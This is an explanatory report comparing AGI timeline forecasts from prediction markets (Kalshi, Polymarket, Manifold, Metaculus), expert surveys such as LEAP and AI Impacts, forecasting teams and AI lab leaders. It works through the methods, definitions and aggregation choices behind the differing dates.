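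| First announcement | Yes, before July | No, before April | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2028 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| April to June 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| July 2028 or later, or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The pair costs 97 cents and always pays at least a dollar. Traders would have closed this gap if they had noticed it and acted. It probably survived because nobody could trade at those prices. PredictMarketCap listed one figure for each deadline instead of separate buying and selling prices. If those figures were midpoints, the pair would have cost more than 97 cents to buy, and spreads averaging three cents or more would have eliminated the guaranteed profit. Polymarket's leading Anthropic band had a spread of 5.6 cents, and there is no reason to expect a narrower one on a little-traded contract about 2028. The listed figures could also have been the latest trades, made days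 apart.

A three-cent gap would not have been worth much even to someone who could trade at the listed prices. The 97 cents would have grown to $1.06 in a 4% savings account by July 2028. With Kalshi's 3.50% interest, the pair would have earned about two cents more than the account before trading fees, or around $2 more on a hundred pairs after more than two years.

A gap of a few cents between two of these contracts should be treated as noise. The 13-point difference between the OpenAI and any-company contracts is too large to dismiss as noise, and so is the rise from 57% to 71% between March and June for a January 2030 deadline.

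### Would the winnings matter after AGI?

People who expect AGI to transform the world sometimes give a different reason for not betting on it. If AGI makes goods nearly free, a few hundred extra dollars will hardly matter, and if it kills everyone, nobody will collect. On this view, a Yes contract pays out only when money has lost its value, so believers should be unwilling to pay full price for it, and the market would understate the chance of AGI.

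The size of the effect depends on how much a dollar is worth after AGI compared with a dollar if AGI has not arrived. If that ratio is *m*, a trader is indifferent between Yes and No when

price ÷ (1 − price) = *m* × belief ÷ (1 − belief)

At a price of 44 cents, ignoring the cost of waiting, this gives:

| Value of a dollar after AGI (*m*) | Belief that fits a 44-cent price |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 76% |
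| One half | 61% |
| The same | 44% |
| Double | 28% |

If traders took the argument seriously, then, a 44-cent price could hide a strong expectation of AGI.

Winners of the existing AGI contracts would probably have time to spend their money before it lost its value. Kalshi and Polymarket pay on an announcement, and a company can announce AGI long before the economy changes much. Roytburg reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared on a Sunday in September that AGI had arrived, and a dollar bought as much the next day as it had before. Traders can also sell their contracts as the price rises, without waiting for AGI.

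The ratio could also be above one. A programmer who expects AGI to take their job may need money most if that happens, so they would be willing to pay more for Yes, as insurance, than the probability of AGI justifies. Someone who thinks AGI will bring very high returns on investment would also value having a dollar to invest at that point.

Comparing Kalshi with Manifold, which uses play money called mana, gives a rough check on whether traders discount real-money AGI contracts. Mana buys nothing whether or not AGI arrives, so a large discount on real-money contracts should make Kalshi's prices lower than Manifold's. In spring 2026, Kalshi's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 was three points higher than Manifold's. This does not rule out a modest discount, because the markets are small and their traders may well copy one another.

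The argument would be much stronger for a contract that paid only once AI had replaced most human work, because winners might receive their money in an economy very different from today's. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that Polymarket and Kalshi may lack the right questions, such as whether scaling up present methods will be enough to reach AGI. To offer a contract on that question, an exchange would need a workable definition of AGI and traders willing to leave their money there until the contract resolved.

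## What expert surveys, panels and forecasting teams say

The organisers of a survey or panel choose whom to ask, whereas anyone who signs up can influence the date on Metaculus or in a prediction market. Organisers can therefore compare economists with computer scientists, for example, and count the people who did not reply. Forecasts from surveys, panels and forecasting teams still differ widely. The forecasting group Sentinel expects superhuman AI in about 2028, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every job by 2116.

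### Who answers LEAP's questions

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, collected in August and September 2025. They were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, so fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. The same questions were also answered by 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

A panel's AGI date could depend on its mix of academics and company staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Those staff may know more about what is coming, but they may also have joined the companies because they already expected rapid progress.

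Panelists answer many questions in each wave and may not spend long on any one of them. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, called his forecasts for it "formal (if rushed)".

### What LEAP counts as AGI

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
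- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The system has to beat people as they performed in 2025, so it doesn't matter if professionals get better by using AI. It also doesn't need a robot, unlike the system in Metaculus's general AI question. But the word "every" makes the definition demanding. An AI that could do 85% of a psychotherapist's tasks and 99% of everyone else's would not count.

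A footnote to the same results describes AGI differently, as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a panelist going by the footnote would probably give a later date.

LEAP asked panelists to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that such a delay is likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey, so the panel may no longer exist to vote in 2050.

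### What 2050 means as an overall chance

The experts' 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40% and moves the median to around 2057. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so the superforecasters' overall chance of AGI by 2047 is also about 40%.

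Multiplying the medians is only approximate because it ignores which panelists gave which answers. Suppose a panel has three members. Ana gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100, Bo gives it 80% and Cy gives it 40%. Asked for the chance of AGI by 2050 if it comes before 2100, one of them says 85%, another 50% and the third 15%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The true median depends on who said what:

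| Ana, Bo and Cy's chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Ana overall | Bo overall | Cy overall | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, 50%, 15% | 81% | 40% | 6% | 40% |
| 15%, 50%, 85% | 14% | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| 50%, 85%, 15% | 48% | 68% | 6% | 48% |

The shortcut is exact in the first row, where the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. Real panelists probably resemble that row more than the other two, so 40% by 2050 is a reasonable estimate. An error of five percentage points would move the overall median by about four years. The institute has each panelist's answers and could calculate the figure directly.

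Experts' other answers in the same wave help explain why their date is so late. They gave a 50% chance that an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. Getting from eight hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings, or under three years at the fastest recent pace. Experts who expect AGI two decades after the eight-hour milestone must therefore think progress will slow down, or that long software projects are a poor guide to other non-physical work. They may also expect a long wait before the panel agrees.

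Experts expect AI to matter a great deal before 2050. The institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least comparable to agriculture, well above the roughly 20% chance they gave that the panel will agree on AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers can raise an average. But the gap also suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

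Superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour milestone. About five months earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed. Superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts since the first wave, which suggests that they were catching up. Both groups have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

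The next two waves did not replace the AGI dates. The ninth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The tenth, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered possible benefits. Even when told to suppose that AI made rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Many experts evidently think that very capable AI would change the economy slowly.

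The 2050 date therefore predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's study of Anthropic. Nobody knows how much they would have changed the panel's forecast.

### The dispute over predicted votes

An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

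The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum writer known as titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists with very different expectations show why:

- The first thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will vote for "rapid", and otherwise nobody will. The average share this panelist expects is 23%.
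- The second is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid.

Two panelists could both answer 23% even if one thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of winning the vote and the other thinks it has none. Neither probability can be recovered from the average of their answers. Titotal also suspected that many panelists had misread the question, which was long and did not restate what they were estimating. If they entered their own probability of rapid progress, the original report may have been close to what they meant, but readers cannot tell how many did this.

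The institute corrected its report and launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It asked about votes because it can count them in 2030 and reward accurate predictions. It would have to appoint a judge to score predictions about whether progress was "rapid".

Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected much less still had to choose the slow scenario as the closest match, so the answers could not show how many people expected AI to stall.

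The AGI question also depends on a future vote, but panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% is a probability and the first problem does not apply.

### How AI Impacts gets one curve from many researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore whether anyone would use the machines. HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work and the machines must be cheaper than people, whereas LEAP's definition lets them cost up to five times as much.

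Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose one gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23, and another gives the same chances for 19, 60 and 139 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times, to each set of answers. The curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass close to three points but not exactly through all of them.

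They then averaged the curves. In the example, the first researcher's curve is at 88% after 22 years and the second's is at 13%, so the average has just passed 50%. The combined median is therefore about 22 years, while the average of the researchers' own medians, 10 and 60 years, is 35.

In October 2023, the answers of 1,714 researchers gave a combined median of 24 years, or 2047.

The choice of curve affects the result. The gamma curve, for example, assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. Someone who gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50 may believe that it will probably never happen. But one gamma curve that fits those answers well reaches 50% after about 155 years, which puts this person's median date for HLMI around the 2170s.

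This has little effect on the 2047 date, because the fitted curve puts this sceptic's probability of HLMI by then at only about 10%, close to their own answer for 20 years. It has a much larger effect on dates far beyond the years researchers were asked about.

### How the wording changes the date

Each researcher answered one of two versions of the question, assigned at random. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, they named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar views, but their medians were 17 years apart.

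| What researchers were asked for in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Years, for set probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| Probabilities, for set years | 34 | 2057 |
| Both versions combined | 24 | 2047 |

The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that people hesitate to give a high probability to something so dramatic within 10 or 20 years, but are comfortable naming a year. Whatever the cause, many researchers evidently have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, so the form of the question affects their answer.

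The wording cannot explain the whole change between surveys. The combined median was 37 years in 2022, and both versions of the 2023 question gave a shorter median.

LEAP asked its panelists for the year AGI would arrive. Similar questions produce earlier dates than questions about the chance of AGI by set years. If the same effect applies to LEAP's panelists, their answers to the second kind of question would have implied a date later than 2050.

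In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, rather than asking for a date or a probability. An area that had come 60% of the way in 12 years would need another eight at the same rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question. However, the calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

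### Why full automation comes out at 2116

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the forecast date for this has been more than 60 years later than the date for machines that can do every task, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

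The researchers who were asked about jobs first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predicted when that would happen. Finally, they gave a date for all occupations. Somebody who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than somebody asked about "every task" in general.

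The gamma curve may add to the gap. The 2023 forecast put full automation 93 years away, in 2116, but researchers who received the fixed-years version usually gave no probability beyond 50 years, so their later probabilities come from the curve. For the sceptic who gave a 20% chance within 50 years, the fitted chance within 93 years is about 34%. The 2116 date therefore depends more on the choice of curve than the 2047 date does.

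The full-automation date also comes from fewer people, 774 compared with 1,714. It more likely reflects researchers' difficulty in imagining every job disappearing than a considered forecast for the next century.

### Other researchers and a newer survey

Researchers' medians had been in the 2040s before. Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 then gave later dates. The groups and definitions differed, so this does not prove that AI researchers came to expect later dates and then earlier ones again.

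Answers vary with respondents' backgrounds even within one survey. In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. People who volunteer to forecast AI expect it sooner still, with a median of 2030 in an online survey reported in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The earlier date may partly reflect that survey's definition of HLMI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work, but readers of an AI forecasting blog are also unlikely to be typical researchers.

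AI Impacts invites authors from a published list of conferences and journals, which guards against this kind of self-selection. In 2023 it found that most groups responded at similar rates. But Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and may know little about the economic and political factors that affect progress.

The results of these surveys are also slow to come out. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as the median from the most recent large survey, which researchers had answered in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran another survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had written in July 2025 that they "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar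 Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

Todd noted that researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers' dates for HLMI depend on the same sort of judgment about how soon AI can do difficult intellectual work, so this miss is a reason to suspect that those dates are also too late. The evidence is not conclusive, because HLMI also requires physical skills, and mathematical proofs are much easier to check than most other work.

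### Small teams of skilled forecasters

A small team can revise its forecast in days. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments, published some of the best-known early estimates for AGI. Each member made a forecast, and the group combined them. Members estimated both the chance of AGI by given years and the years by which AGI had a given chance of arriving, which are the two question wordings that AI Impacts uses.

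In early 2023 the combined forecast gave roughly a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by the early 2040s, counting AI as AGI if it could pass an adversarial Turing test. These dates were much earlier than the 2060 date for HLMI in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, although HLMI is also a harder target. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest because it is older than nearly all of the evidence behind the 2026 forecasts.

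In a team of this size, the method of combining forecasts can matter as much as any one member's view. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds rather than the probabilities. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the usual average is the geometric mean:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

If three people give AGI by 2030 a chance of 2%, 30% and 40%, the plain average is 24%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 15%. The geometric mean treats the difference between 2% and 4% as large because the odds double, so one confident sceptic pulls the result down sharply. This makes sense if the sceptic has good reasons for being so sure, but the plain average is safer if they are merely stubborn. With 1,714 respondents, as in the AI Impacts survey, no one person would have much effect under either method.

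Sentinel is a newer forecasting group that Nuño Sempere, a Samotsvety forecaster, helped found. In November 2026, it moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 19 November 2026).

Sentinel's date is striking because superhuman AI should be harder to build than AGI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30. Together with the 2047 date for HLMI, those answers imply superhuman AI well after the middle of the century. Sentinel's date is decades earlier, and differences in definition can explain little of the gap.

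Croxton links the new expectations to AI speeding up research. Eli Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 for the same reason nine days before Croxton's article appeared. The two forecasts may not be independent. If Sentinel, like Lifland and colleagues, relied on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, an overestimate would make both dates too early. The teams also come from the same small community of forecasters, and Lifland was a member of Samotsvety.

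## The forecasts compared on one scale

The table gives the latest available version of each forecast. Each percentage is the chance that the target will be met by the end of that year. An asterisk marks a figure calculated by drawing a line between or beyond the published ones, and an empty cell means the source gives no figure.

| Group | Target | Date read | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
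| Metaculus, 1,700 members | One system passes the four easier tests | 20 March 2026 | | | | April 2028 |
| Metaculus, 1,800 members | One system passes the four harder tests | 20 March 2026 (25% figure: February) | | 25% | 44%* | August 2032 |
| Manifold traders | AGI, as the market's rules define it | Late 2025 | | | | 2035 |
| Kalshi traders | OpenAI announces AGI | 3 April 2026 (2029 figure: mid-June) | 26% | 45% | | October 2030* |
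| Kalshi traders | Any company announces AGI | 8 June 2026 | 46%* | 71% | | March 2028* |
| Polymarket traders | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 3 June 2026 | | | | |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | | | | 2050 if before 2100; 2057* overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | | | | 2047 if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 1,714 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | October 2023 | 10% | 14%* | 18%* | 2047 |
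| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 19 November 2026 | | | | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), if no slowdown | 10 November 2026 | Over 50% | | | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if no slowdown | 10 November 2026 | 35–65% | | | |

Polymarket's row has no figures because its contract covers only 2026. Traders there gave OpenAI a 12% chance of announcing AGI by the end of that year. Lifland and colleagues wrote that SAR would "likely" arrive in 2027, which appears here as over 50%.

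The readings were taken up to three years apart. Only Sentinel and the AI Futures Project published theirs after both the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and METR's report in November, and they forecast some of the earliest dates for AGI. Comparing their forecasts with Metaculus's date of August 2032 means comparing opinion in November with opinion in March.

Second-hand reports of a forecast can also be wrong. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus's combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. *The Five-Year Mirage* (2026), a newsletter issue from the same month, gave those dates as 2027 and 2031. Copies of the Metaculus site saved by Longterm Wiki in March show a 50% date of September 2032 on one day and August 2032 five days later, so the 80,000 Hours dates look right. The newsletter also wrongly described the 25% date as the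 date by which one in four forecasters expected AGI.

### Changing one thing at a time

Most forecasts in the table differ from one another in several ways, so a gap between two of them could have several causes. The forecasts in each pair below differ mainly in one way.

| What stays the same | What changes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 20 March 2026 | Easier or harder list of tests | 4 years 4 months |
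| Kalshi, mid-June 2026 | OpenAI or any company announces AGI | 25 points by the end of 2029 |
| LEAP's AGI question, spring 2026 | Superforecasters or experts | 3 years |
| OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 | Kalshi in April or Polymarket in June | 3 points |
| HLMI, researchers in 2023 | Asked for years or for probabilities | 17 years |

Similar numbers of Metaculus members answered the two questions, though not necessarily the same people. The gap of 4 years 4 months covers everything the harder list adds, including the model car and the two-hour adversarial Turing test, so it does not isolate the delay due to robotics.

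On Kalshi, the gap was only 13 points around the start of April. The OpenAI price hardly moved between April and June, so nearly all of the change came from growing confidence that a rival would make the announcement. The two contracts also have slightly different rules for confirming an announcement, but they already did in April.

The three-point gap between Kalshi and Polymarket is probably due to the different dates of the two prices. Kalshi's price of 15% on 3 April implied a yearly rate of about 20%. At that rate, two months without an announcement would lower the chance to 12%, which was Polymarket's price on 3 June. The prices don't show that the two exchanges' traders disagreed.

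Gaps in years can mislead, because probability changes more in a year on a steep curve than on a flat one. The overall chance implied by the LEAP experts' answers rises from 20% in 2039 to 40% in 2050, or just under two points a year, so the three-year gap between experts and superforecasters corresponds to five or six points. On Metaculus, weakly general AI reaches 50% in April 2028, when general AI is still below 25%, a gap of at least 25 points. The difference in probability between Metaculus's two targets is therefore at least four times the difference between LEAP's two groups.

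LEAP's two groups may be unusually alike. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they also gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040. The general public's median date for eight-hour software tasks, by contrast, is seven years later than the experts'.

The largest gap in the table of pairs is 17 years, and it comes only from the form of the question. It is about four times the gap between the forecasts for Metaculus's two questions.

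### The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project

LEAP's experts expect AGI much later than the AI Futures Project does, and their different targets cannot explain the gap. On ability alone, LEAP's AGI should arrive first, because the AI Futures Project's target, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, has to match the very best people and LEAP's does not. Yet the AI Futures Project's lowest estimate for the end of 2027 is 35%, while the LEAP experts' answers imply 20% for 2039.

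Three other differences account for some of the gap:

- LEAP's question adds a cost limit and a panel vote. If meeting both takes five years, that removes five years from the gap.
- The AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown. Someone who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out 2027 would reduce its 35–65% to 26–49%.
- The AI Futures Project answered about six months later, with METR's report in hand. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's chance for Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 had been only 23%, according to a reader's comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project.

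The easiest way to remove the effect of the later date is to compare the forecasts as they stood in April 2026, when LEAP's survey opened. Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was then around mid-2029, and the LEAP experts' overall median was about 2057. Subtracting five years for cost and the panel's vote still leaves a gap of about 23 years. The five years is a guess, so the exact gap could differ, but no plausible delay in the vote would close it.

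The rest seems to be real disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

One disagreement is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon build an AI that could do all digital work, because it could work on improving AI. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect AGI late usually dispute this step. They think progress in other fields depends on things a better researcher cannot speed up much, such as collecting data in those fields. A company can test a new training method on its own computers, but it may have to wait months or years to learn whether a medical or business decision was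 good.

Tadepalli thinks such a bottleneck is plausible but isn't sure of it. The stronger point is that METR measured the acceleration of AI research at one company, so its report doesn't show how quickly a superhuman researcher would lead to superhuman lawyers or managers. Someone could accept the whole report, expect SAR in 2027 and still agree with LEAP's experts about AGI.

Forecasters also disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But it notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure can expect both rapid gains and late AGI. It describes this disagreement as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away.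 LEAP's experts, who put 20 years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI, seem closer to Erdil's view.

Forecasters who follow the same evidence and predict the same target still do not fully agree. Eight days after the AI Futures Project called SAR likely in 2027, Mowshowitz put the chance not far below 50%. The difference had been wider before METR's report. Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance before 2029, while Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave full automation of AI research a little under 30% by the same deadline. Its author had recently doubled that figure from about 15% and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". Two specialists may therefore differ by 20 points partly because one has reconsidered the question more recently.

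### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

The research group Goodheart Labs runs the AGI Timelines Dashboard, which combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one. On 23 May 2026 the combined forecast had a median of 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. None of the forecasts in the table has a median of 2031.

Forecasts of different events can be averaged, but the result is not the chance of any one of them. Take three figures for the end of 2029 from the table: 25% for general AI on Metaculus, 45% for an announcement by OpenAI and about 70% for an announcement by any company. Their plain average is 47%. No event on the list has a 47% chance. The average does have a meaning, though:

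average of the chances = expected share of the targets met by that date

If a blend weights its sources equally in this way, a median of 2031 means that forecasters expect half of the listed targets to be met by then. That date is useful to someone who thinks each target captures part of what people mean by AGI, but it is not the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

The expected share depends heavily on which targets are on the list. Removing the any-company contract lowers the average in the example from 47% to 35%, even though the other forecasts are unchanged.

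Settled questions can move the published date in the wrong direction. Suppose the list also includes weakly general AI, with a 60% chance by the end of 2029, which brings the average to 50%. Then an AI passes the Atari test and Metaculus settles the question. If the blend keeps the question and counts it as 100%, the average rises to 60% and the published date moves earlier. If the blend drops the question, the average falls to 47% and the date moves later, even though an AI passed the test.

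Such a blend is still defensible. Nobody has an authoritative definition of AGI, and each question has its own oddities, such as a model car or a company's willingness to use a particular word. Averaging limits the influence of any one oddity, and of a stray bet in a small market. The blend is also more useful for tracking changes than for estimating a date. If every source moves two years earlier after a model release, the average does too, and it matters much less that the sources are forecasting different things.

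The exact formula for combining forecasts may matter less than the choice of sources. Atkinson recombined the individual answers behind one team's AGI forecast by fitting a curve to each and taking the geometric mean of the odds, and got results "pretty similar" to those from the team's own method. However, those forecasters were all answering the same question.

The strongest objection to the Dashboard's 2031 date is that readers may mistake it for the view of forecasters in general. It draws on forecasting-site members and traders but leaves out the surveys. Its interval put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 90%, while the LEAP experts' answers, collected in the same spring, imply roughly 27%. Adding LEAP to the blend would have moved the median later, and adding the AI Futures Project would have moved it earlier. The date therefore depends largely on which sources are included.

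Epoch AI made that choice visible in an older blend of model-based forecasts by publishing the subjective weight it gave each one. It gave half the weight to Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" model, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power AI needs. That model had a median of 2052, but the blend's median was 2089 because most of the other models gave much lower chances for this century. Epoch AI's figures are now out of date, but readers who trusted Cotra's model more could raise its weight.

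For a particular decision, a forecast of the relevant capability is usually more useful than a blend. A government worried about AI taking over AI research needs the SAR row, while one planning for robots in factories needs a target that includes physical work. Most of the questions averaged into the 2031 date are irrelevant to those purposes.

### What lab leaders expect

Leaders of AI companies give dates as individuals, often without a probability, so their forecasts are not in the table. They know about unreleased models, which most forecasters do not. They also have reasons to sound confident, since an early date helps a company raise money and recruit staff.

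On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can. His 65% would equal the top of the AI Futures Project's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the 2027 column, but Minimal AGI is a far easier target. The two forecasts could agree only if AI went from typical human ability to that of the best experts in almost no time.

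Demis Hassabis, who leads the same company, expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Hassabis's AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and one test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Few people could pass that test, and this harder target is enough to explain why his date is a year or two later than Legg's, though the two men probably see much of the same internal evidence.

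An individual's forecast can change quickly. In February 2026, Hassabis said AGI was five to eight years away, or between 2031 and 2034, according to *The Five-Year Mirage*. Eight months later, both ends of his range were several years earlier.

Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took this to require AI that could fully or almost fully automate both AI research and the remote part of scientific research in most fields. On that reading, Anthropic's target is harder to reach than SAR, and its date is at least as early as the AI Futures Project's.

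Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who is developing a rival approach to AI, does not expect AGI soon. At the February summit in Delhi where Hassabis spoke, LeCun called predicting the next word a dead end. He gave no date there, but his argument implies that making today's language models larger will never produce AGI.

Todd suggests that company leaders' recent forecasts have been only slightly too early. What they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is stretched by the same factor of up to three, the range runs from late 2028 to late 2035. This adjustment is rough, because Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions about products and benchmarks, and errors in AGI forecasts may not grow in proportion. The adjusted range includes Metaculus's August 2032 but ends well before LEAP's 2050.

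## How the forecasts moved after model releases and other news

The median forecast on Metaculus's harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, moved from 2057 in mid-2022 to September 2032 in mid-March 2026, and then to 15 April 2030 on 6 December 2026. A comparison that uses the March median therefore places Metaculus members' forecast more than two years later than it is now.

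### When the date fell

| Date read | Median for general AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | about 18 years |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | 10 years |
| July 2023 | October 2031 | 8.2 years |
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 years |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 years |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 years |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
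| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 years |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 years |
| 6 December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 years |

The mid-2022 and July 2023 dates are from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted that article on 18 July 2023, so the forecasts in it could be a few weeks older than the table shows.

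The median date moved about 27 years earlier between mid-2022 and December 2026, and nearly 26 years of that shift had happened by the end of July 2023. Since then, the time remaining until the median date has shortened by almost five years, about 3.4 because time passed and the other year and a half because the date moved earlier.

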